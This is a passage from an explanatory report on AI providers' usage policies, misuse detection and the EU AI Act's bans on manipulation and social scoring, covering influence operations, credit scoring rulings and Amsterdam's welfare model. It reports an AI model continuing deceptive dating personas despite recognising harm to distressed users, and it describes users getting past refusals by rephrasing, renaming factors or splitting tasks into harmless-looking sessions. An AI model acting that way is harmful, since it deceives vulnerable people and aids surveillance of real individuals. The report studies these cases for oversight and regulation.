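| Manipulation | Technique, material distortion and significant harm | Technique that distorts behaviour by impairing decisions | Any manipulation or deception | Deception only, such as scams and impersonation |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Three listed grounds, with significant harm | Deceptive or abusive practices, on the same grounds or others | Any vulnerability | No specific rule |
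| Influence operations | Only where point (a) or (b) applies | Fake personas, hidden sponsors, networks of fake outlets, and tools for running them | Election interference, lobbying and mass campaign messages | Misleading claims about government or democratic processes, meant to deceive |
| Social scoring | Worse treatment, in an unrelated context or out of proportion | Scoring trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent" | Any classification by social behaviour or personal traits | No specific rule, but some automated decisions need human supervision |
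| Exceptions a company can grant | None | Tailored contracts for some government customers | Case-by-case approval | Uses whose public benefit substantially outweighs the harm |

Anthropic's clause on social scoring is narrower than point (c) in one respect, because it could be read as allowing scoring if people are told about the score. A welfare office that told claimants their trustworthiness scores and then cut the benefits of low scorers might comply with the clause and still break EU law, though Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses would require a qualified person to review each cut. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from social scoring, with no such exception. OpenAI's rule has no consent exception either. Read literally, it would stop a teacher from asking ChatGPT to sort pupils by how they behave in class, so its practical effect depends a lot on how OpenAI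 enforces it.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a political campaign to use ChatGPT for help with a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign e-mails or posts at scale, even if every word is true and a person checks each message. The rule blocks a good deal of honest campaigning as well as manipulation, but a reviewer can recognise mass production from an account's records alone.

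All three policies govern what customers do. If a model flatters a user into a delusion without being told to, no customer has broken these policies, but the provider may have violated Article 5.

### From a flag to an appeal

Enforcement usually starts with classifiers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once during a conversation. Anthropic can block or limit an answer in real time, but it does not treat a block as proof of a violation, which is sensible when most flags may be wrong.

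The next step is to look across an account's conversations. A single request for fifty short posts about electricity prices could come from anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Kenyan account that requested batches of exactly 50 posts in several sessions. The user wanted the posts to look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised a minister for stopping a tariff increase, and the user advertised shops with the same template. Clio, the clustering tool used in Anthropic's scan of 1.5 million conversations, can help staff notice such repetition.

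Human investigators then compare the account with outside evidence, such as domain registrations, social media posts and journalists' reports. Other companies also send tips. The Kenyan investigation began with a tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service.

Under its policy, Anthropic can warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it merely suspects a violation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, provides for a notice once Google has confirmed a violation. If violations are repeated, Google can restrict the person's whole Google account. A mistaken restriction would be much worse than losing a chatbot for someone who keeps their e-mail and photographs there.

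All three companies accept appeals. After a ban, Anthropic's investigators turn the patterns they found into new automated detections, so that similar accounts are easier to catch.

### What business contracts hide

Some business customers use services with zero data retention, which keep no copy of a prompt or answer once the model has replied. A classifier can still check each message as it passes, but investigators cannot read the account's history, which rules out most analysis across conversations.

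Anthropic met this problem with a platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a grant application, which led to an investigation and a round of bans. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. The operator of a manipulative sales chatbot could hide the chatbot's history in the same way.

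Resale through cloud companies creates a similar gap. Anthropic's policy applies to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or authorised reseller, and to users of products built on it, but Anthropic may not be able to see what they do. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, has said that model makers cannot access customers' prompts or answers. Amazon then has to look for misuse itself, and it knows less than Anthropic about how people have misused Claude elsewhere.

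Customers have good reasons to want these terms. A hospital or a law firm, for example, cannot let a supplier keep its clients' secrets.

Unauthorised resale has no such justification. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Patterns in such an account are hard to find because its history mixes the work of many people. OpenAI now requires services to get its approval before they give others direct access to its models. A lender that only builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model does not need approval under that rule.

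### Eleven million bans

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025. Bans rose almost eightfold over the next six months, to 11.4 million, according to figures Anthropic (2026) published in July. They had not risen steadily before that. Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in late 2024, and the total fell in the following half-year (Anthropic, 2025).

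| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic does not break these ban totals down by policy. They include violations of its terms of service and accounts from unsupported countries, so someone banned for using Claude for homework in Tehran could count the same as someone banned for spreading propaganda. Anthropic does give some detail on child abuse material. Of 15,079 reports to the US clearing house in early 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against known images. Manipulation leaves no fixed file to match, but Anthropic could still publish how many bans cited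 the manipulation clause.

The totals also count accounts rather than operations. One man in Bangladesh produced fake political news through 29 Claude accounts, while a French advertising agency used one account for a much larger operation that supplied about 70 fake news sites. A company that sells access through thousands of fake accounts would add far more to the total than either.

The number of successful appeals doesn't reliably show how many bans were wrong. In late 2025, Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or 0.12% of the total, but only 3.6% of bans had led to an appeal. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 47,000 bans would have been mistakes. The same calculation for early 2026 gives 1.2 million. Those estimates are probably much too high, since someone who registers thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, though many innocent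 people probably don't appeal either. The jump in the success rate of appeals to 10.6% could mean that bans became less accurate, or that Anthropic became more willing to reverse them.

The ban totals also don't measure how much abuse Anthropic missed. More bans could result from more abuse, better detection, more customers or the same people registering again. To estimate the misses, the company could investigate a random sample of accounts that no system had flagged, though it would need a very large sample to find many violations. It could also have staff run harmless imitations of known operations and count how many its systems catch. That would take less work, but it would only measure detection of the tactics staff thought to imitate.

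### Seventy newspapers and one account

The French agency, LKM Company, sold political influence. According to Anthropic, the agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a chosen slant. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on sites posing as local newspapers. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The sites' politics varied, apparently depending on who was paying.

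The prompts looked fairly ordinary. They asked for articles of a set length in a fixed format with three or four internal links, as a legitimate publisher might. The evidence outside the prompts was more revealing. Someone had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period, and all the sites ran on shared infrastructure that led back to one operator. The reporters named on the articles did not exist. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

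Anthropic rated the network's reach as Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade influence operations from One to Six. Category One is for content confined to a single community on one platform. The articles appeared on the network's own sites and social media accounts, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. The company describes this as early disruption, but its report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the network had probably been publishing for at least three months.

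OpenAI found even less reach in a campaign from China. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Many Americans sincerely hold such opinions, so the comments alone revealed little about the users' purpose. But the users prompted in Chinese while posing as Americans, hid their locations with virtual private networks (VPNs), and had ChatGPT polish work reports about their own operations. OpenAI also noticed that fake X accounts from the tariff campaign and from a related smear campaign had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. It rated the tariff campaign Category One.

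Some influence operations get higher ratings. Anthropic gave a Category Four rating to an operation in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking user had Claude write material that a radio station broadcast every day. The investigation followed a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian operations abroad. Banning the user removes a fast way to write material, but the station still has its transmitter and listeners.

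Article 5 would be difficult to apply even to the French network, which operated within the EU. An authority could easily show deception, but it would also have to show that articles hardly anyone read were reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Anthropic could act under its usage policy without that proof.

### Dating apps with invented people

In the most direct case of manipulation in Anthropic's report, a Chinese studio made money from more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three in four profiles were Claude playing an invented person. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had a message quota and paid for more. The studio also hired real people to make video calls, which reassured suspicious users.

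The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange. A classifier would have needed information showing that the person at the other end believed the profile was real. In a few conversations, some with seriously ill or distressed users, Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning but kept playing the character.

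The accounts were easier to recognise than the conversations. Most belonged to Chinese resale networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse. If the studio had been a registered American company with its own account, those checks might have found nothing.

This case also shows that audience size is a poor measure of manipulation. The French network reached six continents with little detectable effect, whereas the dating apps held long private conversations with people who were paying to continue them. To establish significant harm, an authority would need records of how much each person spent, which the studio and its payment processors hold.

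### Sorting people by their politics

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account being used to build a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or someone acting for it. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with confidence ratings. Claude also wrote Arabic briefings in the style of government reports.

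A market research firm might submit similar batches, but the combination of political labels, locations and official-looking briefings pointed to surveillance, as did more than 255 fake accounts. The system also matched a sales brochure that the journalists' network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real people.

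Labels like these could form a social score under point (c) if someone used them in the EU over a period of time and treated people worse as a result. Claude produced only the labels, and any government use of them would happen later and elsewhere. A provider that waited for evidence of worse treatment would therefore act too late.

In a Chinese case, a user linked to a police academy asked Claude for a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. The user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. OpenAI's model did better when asked for a system to watch the posts of "key persons", giving general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

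### How users hide a purpose

Some users give a false purpose. A Turkish company that Anthropic linked to a network of about a thousand fake accounts in Malaysia presented its platform as a defence against disinformation. When Claude objected to a fabricated dossier, the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. Similarly, when Claude flagged political loyalty as a factor in a scheme for scoring journalists' articles, the Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic gave that factor a neutral name and kept the scores.

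Others split a task into parts that look harmless. An Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent when the same user presented the work as ordinary web development and spread it over smaller sessions. This is hard to catch with any classifier that reads one session at a time, because each part may be harmless by itself. Making the classifier stricter would mostly block ordinary web developers.

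Users also spread work over several accounts or providers. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no provider saw the whole business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an operation may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

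### What accounts reveal

Providers can detect much of this by examining the account as well as the text. If a user splits a job over ten sessions, an investigator can still see it by reading all ten. If the user opens ten accounts instead, the accounts may share a payment card, an internet address or a set of working hours. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit point in two of its Chinese surveillance cases, and it traced logins at the relay with a dozen customers to proxies that a banned account farm had used. Providers that exchange such details can also recognise a user who moves from one provider to another.

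People who hide their location are often careless about everything else. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers, then told Claude which institutions they worked for. They probably thought of the chatbot as a private assistant, and they needed to explain their work to get useful answers.

Account evidence also produces false positives. Journalists and dissidents use VPNs too, and colleagues share offices and internet connections. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a Russian team designing armed drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Banning everyone connected to a suspect can therefore punish people who did nothing wrong. Such a ban may still be justified when the suspect is designing armed drones, but a provider should require stronger evidence before banning connected accounts over a pushy advertisement.

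A more basic weakness is that these signals mainly expose people who hide their identity. A lender that sells ruinous loans through a chatbot may use its real name, pay with a company card and keep a single account. Nothing in its registration would look suspicious, so the provider would have only the text of the conversations as evidence.

### Models that no provider monitors

Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see the conversations or close an account. Before releasing the model, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but a user with some technical skill can remove much of that behaviour with further training.

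A ban may achieve little once a system has been built. In Mali, a consultant apparently working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the finished platform, because it runs on local models.

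Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that other users have also moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards caused them too much trouble. Some organisations plan for such a move from the start. A person tied to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit reports on a campaign against critics of the government. The campaign involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

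A ban can still slow such users down, particularly if the local model is worse. Many evidently prefer the American services, since they go to considerable trouble to reach them. The American services' advantage will shrink for any task that downloadable models do well enough, which probably already includes writing short political comments.

Platforms that distribute a model's output can still act. X appears to have suspended the fake accounts behind the smear campaign against OpenAI without OpenAI's help, and app stores can remove dating apps regardless of which model writes their messages. A lender in the EU that switched its chatbot to a downloaded model would escape the provider's monitoring but would still answer to a regulator.

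## Credit scores and the German SCHUFA ruling

A regulator that investigates such a lender may also have to apply point (c), the ban on social scoring, because lenders score people to decide who can borrow. But EU lawmakers seem to have been thinking more about China than about banks when they began drafting the ban.

### The Chinese system Europeans had in mind

China has no national score that rates each citizen on everything they do and determines what they may have, though many people picture its social credit system this way. Its national government has never planned such a score. Most of the system tracks whether companies obey regulations and helps government agencies work together to enforce them.

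The part that affects individuals most is a blacklist of people who evade court judgments in bad faith. People on the list cannot fly, take high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools. Some local governments also score residents, but participation is voluntary, and a good score earns benefits such as cheaper bus fares or a library card without a deposit.

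The 2021 draft of the AI Act closely matched the popular picture of China's social credit system, though the Act does not mention China. The draft banned scoring only by or for public authorities, and only if it rated people's "trustworthiness". The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, cited China when it asked for a stronger ban. Lawmakers later removed both limits, so the final version also covers private companies, including credit agencies.

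The Guidelines' example of a town that punishes residents for late library books still resembles the imagined system. Point (c) would be harder to apply to the real one, because a blacklist that courts compile from their own judgments may involve no AI. Local reward schemes would not automatically be lawful, because the European Commission says favouring some people can amount to treating everyone else less favourably.

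### Two tests for a credit score

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay, usually from years of records about them. People with low scores pay more to borrow or get no loan. So if an AI system produces the score, most of the conditions in point (c) are easy to meet. The ban then applies only if the data came from an unrelated social context (the context test) or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate (the proportionality test).

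The Guidelines give examples on both sides of the line.

| Practice | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A credit agency scores people on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in line with consumer law | Allowed |
| A credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan | Banned |
| A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | Banned |
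| A car insurer charges more when a device in the car records speeding | Allowed if the increase is proportionate |
| An online shop gives faster refunds to loyal customers who return little | Allowed, since others keep the normal returns process |
| A government rates citizens on their social life, online activity, shopping and punctuality with bills, and low scorers pay more for loans | Banned under both tests |

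Late payment of bills appears in the government's banned score, but it is also a normal part of a credit score. A company therefore has to decide whether each use of each data field is lawful, rather than marking the field itself as lawful.

The life insurance example also suggests that a field can predict an outcome well and still be unrelated to it. Tobacco spending probably helps predict how long a person will live. German data protection law takes a more statistical approach. It requires the data in a score to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised mathematical method, so a field could meet that requirement and still fail the context test.

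The Future of Privacy Forum connects the context test with purpose limitation, the rule in EU data protection law that an organisation may not reuse personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. This helps in designing controls, because companies should already have a record of that purpose. But the two rules differ, because a lender could announce in advance that it will score applicants on their friendships, even though friendships have little to do with repaying a loan.

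One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with the others. The Commission allows authorities to use data on people's behaviour in refugee camps for decisions about resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant and assumes that the authorities follow migration law. A camp and a workplace are different social contexts, so it seems that a legitimate purpose and a proper legal procedure can justify using data from a somewhat different context.

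The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives lenders a clearer rule. They must assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. They may not use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, or obtain information from social networks. The Commission says complying with rules like these may keep a score outside the ban.

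### The loan refusal that reached the EU's highest court

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Businesses routinely check the credit of people who open a bank account or take out a phone contract.

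*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruling in case C-634/21, concerns a woman identified only as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of how it calculated scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

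The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

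The CJEU answered yes because three conditions were met. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, and that the score significantly affected people, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges were also worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it but generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it, so the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company.

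The judgment does not ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Calculating a score also may not count as a decision under Article 22 if the bank treats the score as one minor factor among many. SCHUFA can't tell from its own records how much a score mattered, because the bank knows what happened to each applicant.

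Although the case concerned the GDPR, the Commission cites it to support its view that point (c) can apply when one organisation produces a score and another uses it. The two laws still cover different conduct. A fully automated score that uses only loan repayments can break Article 22 without being a banned social score. Point (c) does not require full automation, so a score that draws on someone's social life can break it even if a person makes the final decision.

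### The right to an explanation

OQ's case left open how much a company must explain, a question the CJEU addressed in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

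According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, how it actually used the person's data. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough. The judges suggested that it might be sufficient to say how much different data would have changed the result.

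Such an explanation might tell an applicant that she would have got the contract with one fewer unpaid bill. She could then check whether the bill was real. But she might not learn that the score also used data from an unrelated context, especially if those data made little difference in her case. An inspector applying point (c) would need the full list of inputs.

Companies can no longer withhold everything by calling it a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

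### Refused electricity within a minute

Austria's data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling in September 2025. A man had ordered electricity online from Unsere Wasserkraft, a supplier owned by the province of Styria. The company welcomed him by e-mail and cancelled the contract a minute later, citing his credit rating. He then found that the credit agency KSV1870 had miscalculated his score, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*.

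The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved in the refusal. As datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* explains, the authority held that KSV1870 had made an automated decision by calculating and sending the score. No exception applied, because the man had no contract with KSV1870 and had not agreed to the scoring, and no law authorised it. The authority accepted that the supplier's own automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, but it reprimanded both companies for poor transparency.

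As a result, the supplier could in principle use an automatic check, but the agency could not lawfully supply this score for it. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented the man, said the decision was not final and that it expected both companies to appeal. The order covers only his data, so it doesn't stop KSV1870 from scoring anyone else.

In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained why its software rejected credit card applications.

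### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, describes a score from 0 to 999 points, based on 12 criteria instead of about 250 data attributes. People can look up their score for free and recalculate it themselves. The points for each criterion are public. For payment problems, for example, someone with none on record gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 152 after two years.

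Checking where 12 inputs came from is much easier than checking 250. But about three-quarters of SCHUFA's business customers had not switched to the new score by March, and they may keep using the old scores until the end of 2028.

It is also unclear whether the new score comes from an AI system. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and a table of points that anyone can add up looks rather like that, but SCHUFA presumably used statistics to set the points. If the score falls outside the Act, point (c) can't apply to it, although the GDPR still does.

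### Four controls

A lender could apply the context test by recording where each data field came from, including the original source, the setting and date of collection, and the stated purpose. A field calculated from other fields should inherit all their contexts. For example, a "financial discipline" rating calculated from bank statements and supermarket loyalty data comes from both settings, even if the lender buys it as a single number.

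This kind of record would have helped in the case of CRIF, another credit agency in Austria. According to noyb, CRIF got most of its core data on people, such as names, addresses and dates of birth, from an address publisher, which the Austrian authority found illegal. Inside Privacy's *Austrian Supervisory Authority Issues Decision on the Collection of Personal Data* describes what appears to be the same decision, from March 2023, in which the authority held that the agency needed people's consent. A record naming an address publisher as the source would have raised the question of consent early. But a lender usually relies on its supplier for this information, and a supplier with something to hide can name a false source.

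A list of permitted fields for each use would then block all other fields automatically. The software that calculates a loan score would receive income but not social media activity, even if the bank holds both. This method produces few errors for the fields on the list, but it works less well for free text, because a field called "adviser's notes" can contain almost anything.

Contracts can limit what a buyer does with a score. An agency might sell it for consumer loans only and forbid the buyer to pass it to landlords or employers. These limits have become more important in Germany because the new SCHUFA score replaces six separate scores for different industries, and others will also want a score that suits banks, phone companies and online shops. The agency can compare a bank's enquiries with the number of loan applications the bank reports, but it will not see scores that the bank e-mails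 to a property company.

Finally, the lender can log each score with the resulting decision, the price, and any changes staff made. The log would help show whether the lender draws strongly on the score. Suppose the lender approved 40 of 1,000 applicants who scored from 590 to 599, and 870 of 1,000 who scored from 600 to 609. Applicants in the two groups should be very similar in other respects, so the score almost certainly explains most of the difference. If other factors mattered more, the approval rate would rise gradually with the score.

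That comparison needs only the lender's own data. An agency that wants to know whether its scores count as decisions should require the lender to share the figures, and a regulator can ask for them. A lender that keeps no log will find it harder to show that any worse treatment is justified, which the Guidelines require it to do.

### Six data fields for one loan

Suppose a German bank is considering an application for a €10,000 loan and has the six data fields below. The choices follow the Consumer Credit Directive and German law where these are clear, and are cautious elsewhere.

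| Data field | Where it came from | Use in the score? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and regular expenses | Payslips and bank statements from the applicant | Yes | The directive names both |
| Two missed instalments on an earlier loan | Another bank, through a credit agency | Yes, if accurate and recent | It concerns the same kind of obligation |
| An unpaid phone bill that the applicant disputes | A phone company, through a credit agency | Not during the dispute | German law usually requires proof of the debt, such as a judgment, or reminders that the debtor did not contest |
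| Postcode | The application form | No, only for contact and identity checks | It can stand in for income or ethnic origin |
| Posts on a social network | A data broker | No | The directive forbids it |
| Payments to a clinic | The applicant's bank statements | No | They reveal information about health |

The bank could defend using the postcode on the grounds that German law allows address data in a score if the score also uses other data and the person has been told beforehand. But this is a weak safeguard, since an agency can meet the first condition by adding one other field.

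The clinic payments come from the same bank statements as the permitted expenses, so the record of sources can't be used to exclude them. The bank also needs to add up the expenses and remove the purpose of each payment before the data reaches the scoring program. Even then, someone with high medical costs will have less money left each month and may get a lower score. The directive seems to allow this, because a lender has to know whether the borrower can afford the loan.

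### Judgements that a list of fields can't make

The proportionality test depends on what the lender does with the score. If the bank charges the applicant 12% interest instead of 6% because they once paid a €40 phone bill late, the total cost of the €10,000 loan rises by about €1,750 over five years. If the late payment raises the chance of default from 2% to 4%, and the bank loses €6,000 on each default, its expected loss rises by only €120, so the extra €1,750 would be hard to justify.

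This calculation helps, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the law compares the treatment with the person's behaviour, not with the lender's risk. A bank might have excellent statistics showing that people who pay one small bill late often default, and a court could still consider a refusal too harsh for a €40 mistake. The service also matters, because refusing someone electricity has more serious consequences than refusing them a second credit card, even if both companies use the same score.

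Lists of fields also deal badly with proxies, which are permitted data that stand in for something the lender may not or should not use. Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publication, reports SCHUFA's assurance that age, origin, sex and name do not enter its new score. But a long credit history generally improves the score, and young people and recent immigrants to Germany usually don't have one. Lenders can reasonably consider the length of a credit history, so it isn't clear that it should be removed from the score. Measuring how much harm a proxy does requires comparing results across groups of people, often using the sensitive data that the lender has kept out of the score.

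Using less data can make credit scoring less fair. Young people and immigrants often have a "thin file", with too little borrowing history for a normal score. Records of rent or phone payments could show that they pay reliably. A strict list of permitted data would protect them from intrusive data use but might also leave them without a loan. Someone has to decide whether phone payments are related closely enough to borrowing, which is a question of degree, before a program can apply the answer.

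### Renaming the score and keeping a human

Renaming a score is the easiest form of evasion. KSV1870 called its product "RiskIndicator", and its terms said that scores "can support" a customer's decision but that the customer assessed the risk. Customers also had to promise to comply with data protection law and to cover KSV1870 against claims. None of this persuaded the Austrian authority, which looked at how the supplier used the score.

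CRIF went further in a different dispute over a refused electricity contract. The supplier said that a low CRIF score was the only reason for the refusal and produced CRIF's report as evidence. According to noyb, CRIF replied that it had not carried out a credit assessment. Renaming a score is unlikely to avoid point (c) either, since even a label can be a social score. A control should therefore look for any value about a person that affects how the company treats them, because a search for fields called "score" would miss these cases.

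A lender can also have an employee approve every refusal. This may keep the lender's own decision outside Article 22, which applies only to fully automated decisions, but the agency's calculation can still count as a fully automated decision if the lender nearly always follows it. Under point (c), the AI output only has to play a sufficiently important part. An employee who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and probably reconsiders few of them.

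Counting the refusals that staff reverse is an obvious check, but it's easy to manipulate because a manager can tell staff to reverse a few unimportant cases each week. A low count can also mean that the score is good. Comparing applicants just above and below the threshold is harder to fake, because the lender would have to approve many people it wanted to refuse.

### What a general model's provider can see

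A lender might use a general-purpose language model to read bank statements and label each applicant "stable" or "unstable". The model's provider would see a request to summarise financial documents, of the kind that accountants and debt advisers also send. The provider would not normally see whether the lender stores the label, combines it with earlier ones, or refuses applicants because of it. Instead of asking for a label, the lender could request a short description and have its own software turn words such as "irregular income" into points.

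The provider also has no reliable way to check which context the data came from. Text from a loan application and text copied from a social network look much the same once pasted into a prompt. A classifier could flag requests to rate people's reliability, but it would also flag requests from teachers marking group work and managers writing references. The provider could require business customers to say whether they score people and to keep the four kinds of record described above, but the provider would depend on honest answers.

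Using a model in this way also makes the lender's own controls less reliable. If the lender sends whole bank statements, the model can use clinic payments, a foreign-sounding name or donations to a church, and its label will not show whether it did. The lender should therefore assume the label is based on everything in the documents, or remove the forbidden details before the model reads them.

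## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applications to pick out those that staff ought to investigate. It had most of the controls that a careful lender might use. The city restricted the data the system used, left final decisions to people and tested whether the scores treated some groups worse than others. It then abandoned the system because it could not be sure that the scores were fair.

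The city gave journalists Smart Check's code, documents and results, so outsiders know an unusual amount about it. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the story of the project is in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

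### Two Dutch scandals

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and many fell into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The tax authority had used a self-learning risk model whose criteria included being a single mother, according to Amnesty International Nederland (2025). Another government system, SyRI, combined records on debts, household composition and the use of water and electricity to find people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

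### How Smart Check scored an application

Normally, an Amsterdam caseworker reviews each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first look. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt rather than catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

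The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of machine learning that calculates a separate effect for each data field and adds the effects together, so staff could see how much each field raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 fields. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, lists their sources: the population register for addresses and housing, and the welfare department's own files for income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

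The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from investigators' opinions about which cases had deserved attention. The city admitted that those opinions were partly subjective. If staff had misjudged one group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same.

Second, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a mixture overestimates the risk in ordinary applications. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation.

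In March 2022, before the city ran its first test, the Participation Council asked it to stop the project. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed the applicant's year of birth and some other fields, but continued the project.

### Four ways to count wrongly flagged people

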